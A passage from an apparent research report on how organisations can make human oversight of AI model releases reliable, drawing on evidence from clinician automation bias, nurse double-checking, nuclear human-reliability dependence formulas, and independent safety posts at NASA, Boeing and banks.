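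There is better evidence for changing what the physicians see. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer version of ChatGPT, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, which the researchers derived from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

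The warnings are a role-based safeguard, since the next physician in the post would see them too. They don't necessarily improve anyone's judgement. A physician may have moved her trust from the recommendation to the coloured light, and would then probably follow a light that was wrong. The trial still suggests that even people who have taken a course have room to improve, and that an organisation can help them without replacing or retraining them.

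### What training did for nurses

Hospitals have tried for decades to reduce errors in giving medicines by training nurses and changing their tools and routines. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, Eze, Marufu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies of such attempts in hospitals for adults. In the 14 studies they could combine, the odds of an error were about 30% lower with an intervention than without one, although results varied enormously between studies. They found that technology built into the nurses' workflow was the most effective type of intervention.

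In a Swedish study in the review, nurses took a one-day course in clinical pharmacology and then looked for problems with their patients' medicines. They found 86 clinically significant problems that usual care had not detected. Yet 18% of patients in the trained nurses' group used inappropriate drugs, against 17% in the comparison group, and patients returned to hospital about as often in both. The course seems to have helped nurses notice problems without improving results for patients. One possible reason is that nurses can point out a bad prescription but generally need a doctor to change it.

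A tool can help a nurse who has no extra skill. In an American emergency department, staff made errors in 14% of heparin infusions when they used a dose calculator and in 23% when they did not. The researchers looked back through records, so careful staff may have been more likely to use the calculator. Tools also depend on people being willing to use them as intended. When Dutch researchers watched nurses give medicines with a barcode system, the nurses did not follow the prescribed procedure in 63% of nearly 5,800 administrations.

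The comparison with AI is relevant because hospitals have had much longer to work on medication errors than AI companies have had to work on oversight, and a day of teaching did not solve the problem. But these nurses were trying to give medicines correctly, which is a different task from spotting someone else's error.

### Can working with AI wear skill away?

Training also has to last, because an overseer who once did a task herself may lose the ability to judge it after an AI system takes it over. *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and writes none herself. She may gradually lose her feel for what a contract has left out. If this happens often, better AI would weaken oversight, because people would have fewer chances to practise just as the system's mistakes became harder to spot.

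The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect growths. They then used it on some days and not on others.

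The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on days without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for this six-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

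The study shows that detection without AI fell in these centres soon after they introduced AI, by more than chance would easily explain. It can't show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed capacity for the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The second group of patients may therefore have had fewer adenomas to find.

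Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the decline remained. They could not adjust for everything, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined. They also note that rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which would happen if those centres had just had an unusually good three months.

Results from the days with AI add to the doubt. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, even though AI raised detection by about eight percentage points on average in randomised trials. Loss of skill could explain the low rate if it also affected the doctors when they used AI, but so could a change in the patients.

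Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest, based on the same figures, that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have concentrated less without AI because they had become used to its help, or they may have hurried because they had more patients. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which might have helped to tell these explanations apart. A hospital could address inattention with reminders or haste with longer appointments, but neither would restore a lost skill. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow, stay the same or disappear.

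Other studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes research by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. The researchers found that the doctors' performance without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, while those with low rates stayed about the same. However, the research team included developers of the AI system. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a prospective trial that found no gain or loss of skill.

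Loss of skill is therefore a plausible danger, but the evidence from colonoscopy is weak and conflicting. No one seems to have measured it in a comparable way among people who review AI test reports. These reviewers may be at greater risk than the Polish doctors, because someone who lets AI summarise every report may stop reading full reports altogether. The doctors still did every examination themselves and worked without AI on some days.

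*The oversight paradox* proposes that overseers regularly practise working without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The article reports no trial of this in AI oversight. But the proposal would shift responsibility for keeping skills up from the overseer to the organisation, which would write the practice into the role and set aside time for it, so that it would not depend on how conscientious a particular overseer was.

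### Talent programmes

A *talent programme* is an organised effort to recruit, train or place people in AI safety or oversight work. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors for a period of research. AI developers run fellowships in which outsiders do safety research guided by company staff. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recruits researchers and engineers directly.

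Such programmes have a clear advantage over a 20-hour course, because months of supervised research should teach people a good deal about how AI models behave and how tests of them go wrong. That is the subject matter for someone who oversees the release of models, and in the experiments with radiologists, people who knew their subject well were the hardest to mislead.

The usual evidence of a programme's success is that its graduates publish papers and get jobs in the field. A job shows that an employer thought well of the graduate, but not how often she would approve a seriously flawed report. Job placement is also hard to interpret as a measure of training, because a selective programme admits people who might have found similar jobs anyway. A fair comparison would also follow the applicants it narrowly rejected.

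Research also differs from oversight. A researcher chooses a question, has months to answer it and earns credit for a discovery. A reviewer receives someone else's evidence, often has a deadline and may have to disappoint colleagues by refusing approval. Some good researchers will also be good reviewers, but there is no reason to assume all of them will.

A programme could measure oversight directly by giving its participants test reports with planted faults, at the start and at the end, and giving the same reports to comparable people who had not taken part. Some reports would need to have no faults, so that nobody could score well by rejecting everything. The test would produce a miss probability and a false-alarm rate for each group. None of the programmes mentioned here appears to have published such results, so it is unknown whether their graduates make reliable overseers.

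Training and talent programmes are still worth having, because every role-based safeguard needs a qualified person in the role, and somebody has to train that person. A written procedure for reviewing test reports is of little use to a company that can't find anyone who understands the reports.

An organisation gains more from a larger pool of candidates if it can tell which ones are skilled. Suppose one candidate in five is a skilled reviewer. An organisation that can identify skill perfectly has a 49% chance of choosing a skilled reviewer from three candidates and an 89% chance from ten. An organisation that picks at random has a 20% chance in both cases.

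A larger pool can still help the second company by shortening vacancies. Suppose each reviewer stays for three years and the company then takes six months to find a successor, during which it releases models without a review. The post is empty 14% of the time. If a reviewer misses 10% of faulty reports, and every faulty report gets through while the post is empty, about 23% get through in the long run. If the company takes only one month to find a successor, the figure falls to about 12%, even though the reviewers are no better than before.

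## How much safety does a second checker add?

An organisation that can't find one excellent reviewer can appoint two ordinary ones. Using two checkers is already common where mistakes can do serious harm. Two radiologists read the same mammogram, two nurses check the same injection, and under the EU's AI Act two people must separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. In principle, if two average reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of them, compared with 5% for the skilled reviewer in the invented example.

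In practice, misses are usually related. Two reviewers who read the same badly written report tend to overlook the same problem, and a second reviewer who knows that a respected colleague has approved the report may only skim it. *Dependence* between checks is the degree to which one checker's failure makes the next checker's failure more likely. The second reviewer cuts misses tenfold if there is no dependence, but if dependence is complete, she adds cost without catching anything more.

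### How engineers calculate human error

Nuclear engineers have tried for decades to quantify dependence. In their field, *human reliability analysis*, they identify the ways people could fail at a task and estimate how likely each failure is. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, explain that the estimates may come from data, models or expert judgement, and that analysts use them with equipment failure rates to work out the risk of an accident.

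One of the most widely used methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US nuclear regulator that was finalised in 1983. The analyst divides a job into steps and draws them as a tree in which each step branches into success and failure. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path. This works only if the probability at each step is adjusted for what happened at the step before.

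In one of the handbook's examples, a technician calibrates three instruments. If he had a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one wrong, and the errors were unrelated, the chance of getting all three wrong would be 1 in a million. But he uses the same test equipment for all three, and he has a 1 in 100 chance of setting it up incorrectly. If he does, he will adjust the first instrument wrongly, and the second will also seem to need adjusting. Swain and Guttmann judged that he would become suspicious at that point nine times out of ten. The other time in ten, he would carry on and get all three wrong. The chance of three errors is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the first estimate.

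Swain and Guttmann called complete independence between a worker and the person who checks the work "most unusual". They thought complete dependence was also unusual, though less so, and that most cases lay somewhere in between.

They illustrated the range with a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures, then adds it again in the same direction, will probably repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up lowers the dependence but doesn't remove it, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If she waits a day and starts afresh, her arithmetic will be practically independent of the first attempt. But if she misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, she will probably misunderstand it again. If she gives a tax firm a believable but incorrect record of her expenses, the firm can't find the error however skilled its staff are, because it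 has no other information to check the record against. A reviewer of AI models who sees only what the test team wrote is in much the same position.

### Two average reviewers at five levels of dependence

THERP divides this range into five levels, each with its own formula. Let *k* be the second reviewer's miss probability when the first reviewer has no influence on her. The table shows the chance that she misses a fault that the first reviewer missed, with results for two average reviewers, each with a miss probability of 0.10.

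| Dependence | Chance of a second miss after a first | With *k* = 0.10 | Chance that both miss | Faulty reports approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.10 | 0.010 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 23 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 100 |

The five formulas are versions of a single one:

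chance of a second miss after a first = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*

Here *d*, the degree of dependence, is 0, 5%, about 14%, 50% or 100%. One way to read the formula is that when the first reviewer misses a fault, the second repeats the failure in a share *d* of cases and otherwise checks as well as she would have alone.

One skilled reviewer with a miss probability of 0.05 approves 50 of every 1,000 faulty reports, slightly fewer than the 55 approved by two average reviewers with high dependence. She also costs one salary instead of two. The average pair does better than her only if their dependence is below about 44%.

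A better second reviewer helps little when dependence is high. Replacing the second average reviewer with the skilled one reduces the number of faulty reports the pair approves from 55 to 52.5 per 1,000. Even someone who never missed a fault on her own would only reduce it to 50. Keeping the same two average reviewers but lowering their dependence from high to low would reduce it to 14.5. An organisation that already has two reviewers may therefore gain more by changing how they work together than by recruiting a better second one.

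The formulas also suggest that a skilled reviewer should go first. With high dependence, a skilled reviewer followed by an average one would approve 27.5 faulty reports per 1,000, about half as many as in the reverse order. This result depends on THERP's assumption that the first check influences the second but not the other way round. It also assumes that the second reviewer tries equally hard whoever went first, which may not be true.

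All these figures are based on either reviewer being able to block a release. If the company blocks a release only when both object, two independent average reviewers would let through 190 of every 1,000 faulty reports, compared with 100 for one reviewer alone. However, letting either reviewer block a release also means refusing more sound reports. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of sound reports, independently of the other, the pair will refuse 19%.

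### Where the weights come from

Swain and Guttmann chose the weights of 5%, 14% and 50% to give believable answers for nuclear plants, rather than deriving them from measurements. They rejected a logarithmic scale as too optimistic. For two successive steps that each have a 0.3% chance of error, that scale put the chance of both errors at about 4 in 100,000 under low dependence, while the formula in the table gives about 16 in 100,000. They admitted that much of the handbook rested on their own judgement and wrote, "we hope that others will verify our speculations".

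Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights had no documented technical basis, yet engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. They tried to estimate dependence from the mistakes student operators made while raising a reactor's power from 2% to 50% on a simplified simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%.

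These estimates come from only 12 to 16 trials for each pair of actions. In one pair, five of 15 students failed the first action, and one of those five also failed the second, which gives a dependence of about 20%. In another, only one of 16 students failed the first action, and that student also failed the second, which gives a dependence of 100%.

The calculation also needs a base rate, which is how often students would fail the second action if the first had no influence on it. Yang and Park could not measure this, so they took a value of 0.1% from SPAR-H. However, students failed the first actions in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. Some of those failures may have followed from earlier mistakes, but 0.1% still looks very low for students. If the true base rate was 20%, the pair with one repeat failure out of five would show no dependence. The list also leaves out pairs in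 which no student failed both actions, which pushes the estimates up further.

All the data came from one scenario, and Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary. They also measured how one mistake by an operator leads to another, not how one person's check affects a colleague's. A company therefore can't use the experiment to work out which row of the table describes its reviewers. But the results suggest that dependence varies a lot between tasks, so a company shouldn't assume it is low.

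In a newer method from the US nuclear regulator, described in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022), analysts look for the causes of dependence. These are things that two actions share, such as a system, a procedure, a location, the same staff or a short period of time. For each cause they can't rule out, analysts raise the estimated probability of the second failure. For instance, if the first failure gives people a wrong idea of what is happening, and the two actions involve closely linked reasoning, analysts combine an extra failure probability of 0.3 with the original one. For a reviewer with *k* = 0.10, this would raise the chance of a second miss to 0.37, between THERP's moderate and high levels.

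### Nurses who check in pairs

Hospitals offer better evidence about two people checking the same thing, because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an *independent check*, the second nurse works without seeing the first nurse's result or reasoning. In a *primed check*, she already knows what the first nurse found or expects, for example because he hands her a syringe and tells her the drug and dose.

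In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses completed a double-check for more than 93% of those, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. Almost all the others were primed, meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check.

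The required double-checks had no statistically significant benefit. The odds ratio for an error with a double-check was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The interval is wide partly because nurses skipped or did not finish the double-check for only 231 doses, which left few for comparison. The study is reasonable evidence that primed checks did not help much, but it provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were so few.

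For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and they did so for about a quarter. Errors were less likely with these voluntary checks (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. But this was not an experiment, so the doses or the nurses may have differed in other ways. If nurses did ask when they were unsure, judgement about when to ask for a check may matter more than a rule requiring one every time.

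Double-checking also takes time, and in Sydney each check occupied the second nurse for an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. That could be worthwhile if it prevented serious harm, but *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of 13 studies, found none that examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Of the three studies it rated as good, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. An older study, described in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. This is a reduction of more than a quarter, but it amounts to less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers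 doubted that it mattered clinically.

A randomised simulation published in March 2026 finally tested independent checks properly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in pairs, in 41 two-hour sessions. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in random order. The researchers planted errors in the medicines, which gave the nurses 640 chances to detect one.

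| Nurses | Errors detected with a single check | Errors detected with an independent double-check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

Independent double-checks helped overall, but the benefit came entirely from the experienced nurses. On single checks, these nurses detected fewer errors than the early-career nurses, so being better at checking alone does not explain the benefit. The difference on single checks may be due to chance, and the figures by experience come from a secondary analysis, so they are less certain than the overall result.

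These results allow a rough estimate of the dependence between two real checkers. Nurses missed 33.7% of errors on single checks. Two fully independent nurses would both have missed about 11%, but nurses who double-checked missed 22.3%. In the formula above, this corresponds to a dependence of 49%, almost exactly THERP's high level. The same calculation for experienced nurses gives 17%, close to the moderate level. Early-career nurses detected a smaller share of errors with double-checks than without them, so no value of *d* fits.

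This estimate is rough, because it treats any loss of effort by the first nurse as dependence. It also ignores the researchers' statistical adjustments, which made the benefit smaller and would imply even more dependence. But it shows that requiring two people to check separately may not make their checks independent.

The double-checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The researchers concluded that independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal policy and that hospitals might gain more by making nurses better at single checks. That conclusion favours investing in people, although the trial didn't test any training.

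### Why people make less effort in pairs

Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The researchers saw this as evidence of *social loafing*, putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. Psychologists have also observed it in people pulling on a rope or clapping their hands. People tend to do it more when nobody can identify their contribution, when their partner is good at the task, or when their work duplicates somebody else's, as a second check is meant to do.

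In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested whether people search less carefully when someone else inspects the same image. In each of two experiments, participants looked for rare targets in images that resembled mammograms. About 20 people worked alone, and about 40 worked in pairs, one after the other.

In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Neither inspector showed signs of loafing, and pairs found more targets than people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, and this reduced the time they spent searching. They still found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, possibly because they could see the marks. Pairs again found more targets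 than individuals.

Other experiments that Cymek describes had worse results. In one, two people monitored the same automated chemical plant at the same time, and each relied on the other so much that together they cross-checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone. In another, people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors only if the first reviewer had been highly reliable. This is a reason to be careful about putting the best reviewer first, since her reputation may make the second reviewer less thorough.

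Loafing alone would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of an independent second check. Suppose two average reviewers relax and each misses 20% of faults instead of 10%. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults will get past both, compared with 10% for one careful reviewer. Each would have to miss more than 31% before the pair did worse. But if their misses are highly dependent, 12% will get past both, and the company would do better with one careful reviewer.

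These problems also arise outside laboratories. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) reviewed checking at a British nuclear operator, where a large proportion of human failures involved checks. Two-person checks had become superficial, staff believed somebody else would spot any errors, and people hesitated to challenge higher-ranking colleagues. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants carried out a median of only one of the seven double-check items, and physicians did not do significantly better than nurses.

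### How extra people can reduce safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make these sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) lists three mechanisms from Sagan's article: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

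Common-mode error occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once, or when an added safeguard creates a new way for the system to fail. An extra guard, for example, could help a thief. Similarly, every extra reviewer of an AI model is one more person who needs access to confidential test results and perhaps to the model itself. Social shirking occurs when each person leaves the work to the others, and is essentially the loafing that psychologists have studied.

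Overcompensation means taking more risks because one feels protected. Suppose 10% of a company's test reports contain a serious fault, and one average reviewer, who misses 10% of faulty reports, checks them. Then 1% of all reports are both faulty and approved. The company adds a second average reviewer, with high dependence between the two, so together they miss 5.5% of faulty reports. The test team, knowing that two people will read its reports, becomes less careful, and the share of faulty reports rises to 20%. Now 0.20 × 0.055, or 1.1%, of all reports are faulty and approved, so the company has become slightly less safe. If the reviewers had been independent, the figure would have fallen to 0.2%, even with the test team being less careful.

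Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a simple security system, added guards to it, and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Such a simulation shows that a mechanism could work under certain assumptions, but not how often it does at real sites. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards, unlike spare parts, affect one another's performance. He added that the same problem arises wherever an organisation decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

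Sagan's argument is best read as a warning about what can happen. In Cymek's experiments, pairs found more targets than individuals even when the second person searched less. Experienced nurses also detected considerably more errors with an independent colleague. A second checker will probably help somewhat, but much less than multiplying the two checkers' probabilities of missing an error would imply.

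### Making two checks more independent

The simplest change is to hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has recorded her own. Otherwise she may skim a report because a colleague has already approved it. A written rule may not be enough, since nurses in Sydney almost never made independent checks even though their policy required them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped double-checks for reasons including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague. A company could more easily keep reviewers separate by having its review software hide the first verdict and giving the second reviewer enough time to read the report from the beginning. It would lose some of the help that the first inspector's marks gave in avoiding false alarms, but the reviewers could still discuss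 disagreements afterwards.

Concealment doesn't help if both reviewers rely on the same faulty evidence. The technician's three calibrations all went wrong because of one piece of test equipment, and two reviewers of an AI model can both go wrong if the test team has left out an important result. Two reviewers who read a summary by the same AI system would both miss whatever it omitted, even if they never spoke to each other. The second reviewer could instead work from the raw logs, or ask a different team to repeat some of the tests.

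Reviewers can also use different methods, as the taxpayer does when she adds the column from the bottom up. One reviewer might check whether the results meet the company's thresholds while the other tries to make the model misbehave. Kichline and colleagues treat two actions as completely dependent if both follow the same procedure, an error in that procedure caused the first failure, and people have no opportunity to recover. This could happen to two reviewers who share an incomplete checklist. In Yang and Park's preliminary analysis, estimated dependence was about 40 percentage points lower when two actions were different types of task, but higher when they involved different kinds of thinking. The drawback of using different methods is that each reviewer may be weak at finding the faults the other's method is designed to catch. A fault that only one of them could detect then gets no second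 check.

Finally, reviewers can report to different managers. Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar status, training and responsibilities. If two reviewers both answer to the executive who wants to release the model, the same pressure may lead both to overlook a doubtful result, even if neither can see the other's verdict. A junior reviewer may also hesitate to contradict a senior one in the same department. Separate managers would reduce these pressures, but the studies of nurses and inspectors do not appear to have measured by how much.

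## Does an independent post with power to stop work protect oversight?

Giving two reviewers different managers makes each a little freer to object. An organisation can go further by creating a post whose holder doesn't depend on the people she checks and can stop their work without asking them. Banks have chief risk officers, NASA has technical authorities, and some AI developers have comparable posts. The independence of such a post depends on several arrangements, and an organisation can get some right and others wrong.

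| Part of the post | What tends to go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Someone outside the checked team appoints and removes the occupant | Managers choose a compliant person, or replace one who objects |
| Separate funding | The team decides how much checking to pay for |
| A separate reporting line | Objections go to the manager they would embarrass, and may go no further |
| A right to information | The occupant sees only what the team chooses to show her |
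| Stop authority over named decisions | She can only advise, and the team can ignore her |
| Few people who can overrule her, none of them in the team | A manager with a deadline cancels the stop |
| A written record of dissent and overrides | Nobody can later tell who knew what, so ignoring a warning costs little |

These parts depend on one another. To block a faulty release, the occupant needs the relevant information, has to recognise the fault, must be willing to act, and must then withstand any attempt to overrule her. If each probability below assumes that the earlier steps went well, then:

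chance of a successful stop = informed × recognises the fault × acts × stop survives

Suppose each step has a 90% chance of success, except willingness to act, which has a 50% chance. Only 36% of faulty releases would then be stopped. Hiring someone who recognised every fault would raise this to about 41%, while increasing willingness to 90% would raise it to 66%. The miss probabilities of the three invented reviewers covered only recognising the fault.

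### Columbia's silent safety staff

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. About two weeks later, the shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this was not true in practice. Safety staff were in the groups that discussed the foam strike during the flight, but they were largely silent.

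The shuttle programme's safety staff had little of the independence described in the table. The programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so it decided how much oversight to pay for, and the safety staff's livelihoods depended on the programme they checked. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He advised the programme on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work. The programme controlled cost and schedule as well as the technical requirements, which it could waive.

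Information also failed to reach the people in charge. Engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown it. Other engineers emailed their worries to colleagues, but the emails never reached the team managing the mission. That team spent three minutes on the engineers' damage assessment, which had taken 40 minutes to present earlier. Missing information can't fully explain the safety staff's silence, however, because some of them were on the team assessing the damage.

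After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, an official inquiry recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office, but gave its head no direct authority and left safety staff dependent on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it. For about 17 years, NASA had a safety office that looked independent on an organisation chart but had little power over the shuttle programme.

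The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This authority would set technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board also wanted headquarters' safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

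The investigators based this partly on Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which separates technical authority from the management of cost and schedule. The Navy had operated its reactors for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. They also used the Aerospace Corporation as a model, which independently verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready for launch. They reported a failure rate of 2.9% for those rockets, against 14.6% for commercial ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of independence, because Naval Reactors also trains its staff intensively, and the Air Force and commercial launches may have differed in other ways.

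### How NASA built its technical authority and then changed it

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again, and to send Congress annual reports. SpaceNews reported that NASA chose Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to set up the authority. He had briefed the investigators on how the Navy keeps its submarines safe, and he started the job in June 2004.

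In the first version, NASA's chief engineer gave *technical warrants* to individual experts. Each warrant covered either a system, such as the shuttle's orbiter, or an engineering discipline. Its holder set the technical requirements in that area and approved any exceptions. Warrant holders could not report to a programme manager, and their work was funded separately. On questions of human safety they had the same authority as the programme manager, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters.

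This version met many of the requirements in the table, but NASA gave the authority to people rather than positions. It defined a warrant holder as a person the chief engineer had chosen. If that person left, the chief engineer had to find another expert and issue a new warrant.

In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA began to replace the warrants. It moved technical authority into the engineering departments at its centres, where it followed the existing chain of command, and transferred responsibility for requirements from individual experts to those departments. This made the authority more role-based, but it also moved it closer to the engineers who worked on the projects, which may have made it less independent in practice.

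Griffin wanted three separate assurances before each flight. The technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager that the programme had met them, and the safety office that the manager had complied. The system now has branches for engineering, safety and health (NASA, *Technical Authority Process*, 2007). When people in separate lines of authority disagree, the dispute moves up a level in each line, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. Leitner (2023) explained in a NASA seminar that a formal dissent can reach the administrator.

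NASA kept this structure after a review recorded in its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018). Since May 2026, however, its associate administrator, the agency's highest-ranking civil servant, has also served as chief engineer (NASA, 2026). NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* describes engineering authority as passing from the administrator to the associate administrator and then to the chief engineer. An engineer who appeals against the chief engineer's decision may therefore be appealing to the same person.

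The overlap resembles the one that investigators criticised in 2003, but it is less worrying in one respect, because under the same reorganisation the directorates that run NASA's missions report directly to the administrator and not to the chief engineer. NASA argues that the combined post protects the autonomy of engineering decisions.

The shuttle's later record isn't enough to judge whether the technical authority worked. NASA flew it 22 more times before retiring it in 2011 and lost no more crews. But it had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 flights without a loss was about two in three. NASA also made technical changes after the accident, which would have reduced the risk regardless of who held authority.

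### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. Under its Organization Designation Authorization scheme, Boeing employees use the FAA's authority to check Boeing's own aircraft. They know the aircraft well and have legal powers, but Boeing pays their salaries and controls their careers.

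Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved a flight-control system called MCAS. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS and raised the question of whether employees who worked for the FAA had faced undue pressure, according to Claims Journal (2020).

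In a second review in 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the scheme did not ensure that Boeing's certification staff were independent enough. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee described specialist engineers whose warnings went unheeded while Boeing and the FAA were certifying the 737 MAX and the 787. It also described "relentless" schedule pressure on 737 MAX production staff.

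These reviews don't show that a manager's pressure on a certification employee caused the crashes. The FAA didn't know how MCAS worked, so it could have missed the fault even if every Boeing employee had felt free to object. But the case does show that legal power and technical knowledge are not enough to make a reviewer independent if her employer wants the product approved.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021) presents the law as a result of the committee's own investigation. The law requires FAA approval for new members of a manufacturer's certification unit, and it prohibits supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with their work. Supervisors who interfere risk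 a penalty, but the manufacturer still pays the unit's staff.

The problem persisted. In a 2021 review, the inspector general said that "much work remains" on the FAA's certification processes (Gates, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, 2021). Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA was still struggling with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's manufacturing, and made 16 recommendations. The auditors called the FAA's efforts "not effective" (AIN, *DOT IG*, 2024). This audit dealt with manufacturing more than design approval, so it is only indirect evidence about the 2020 law. Complaints can also increase because employees feel safer making them, so the number of allegations is a poor measure of pressure.

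### Chief risk officers and bank losses

NASA and Boeing are single cases, but many banks have chief risk officers, so researchers can compare banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

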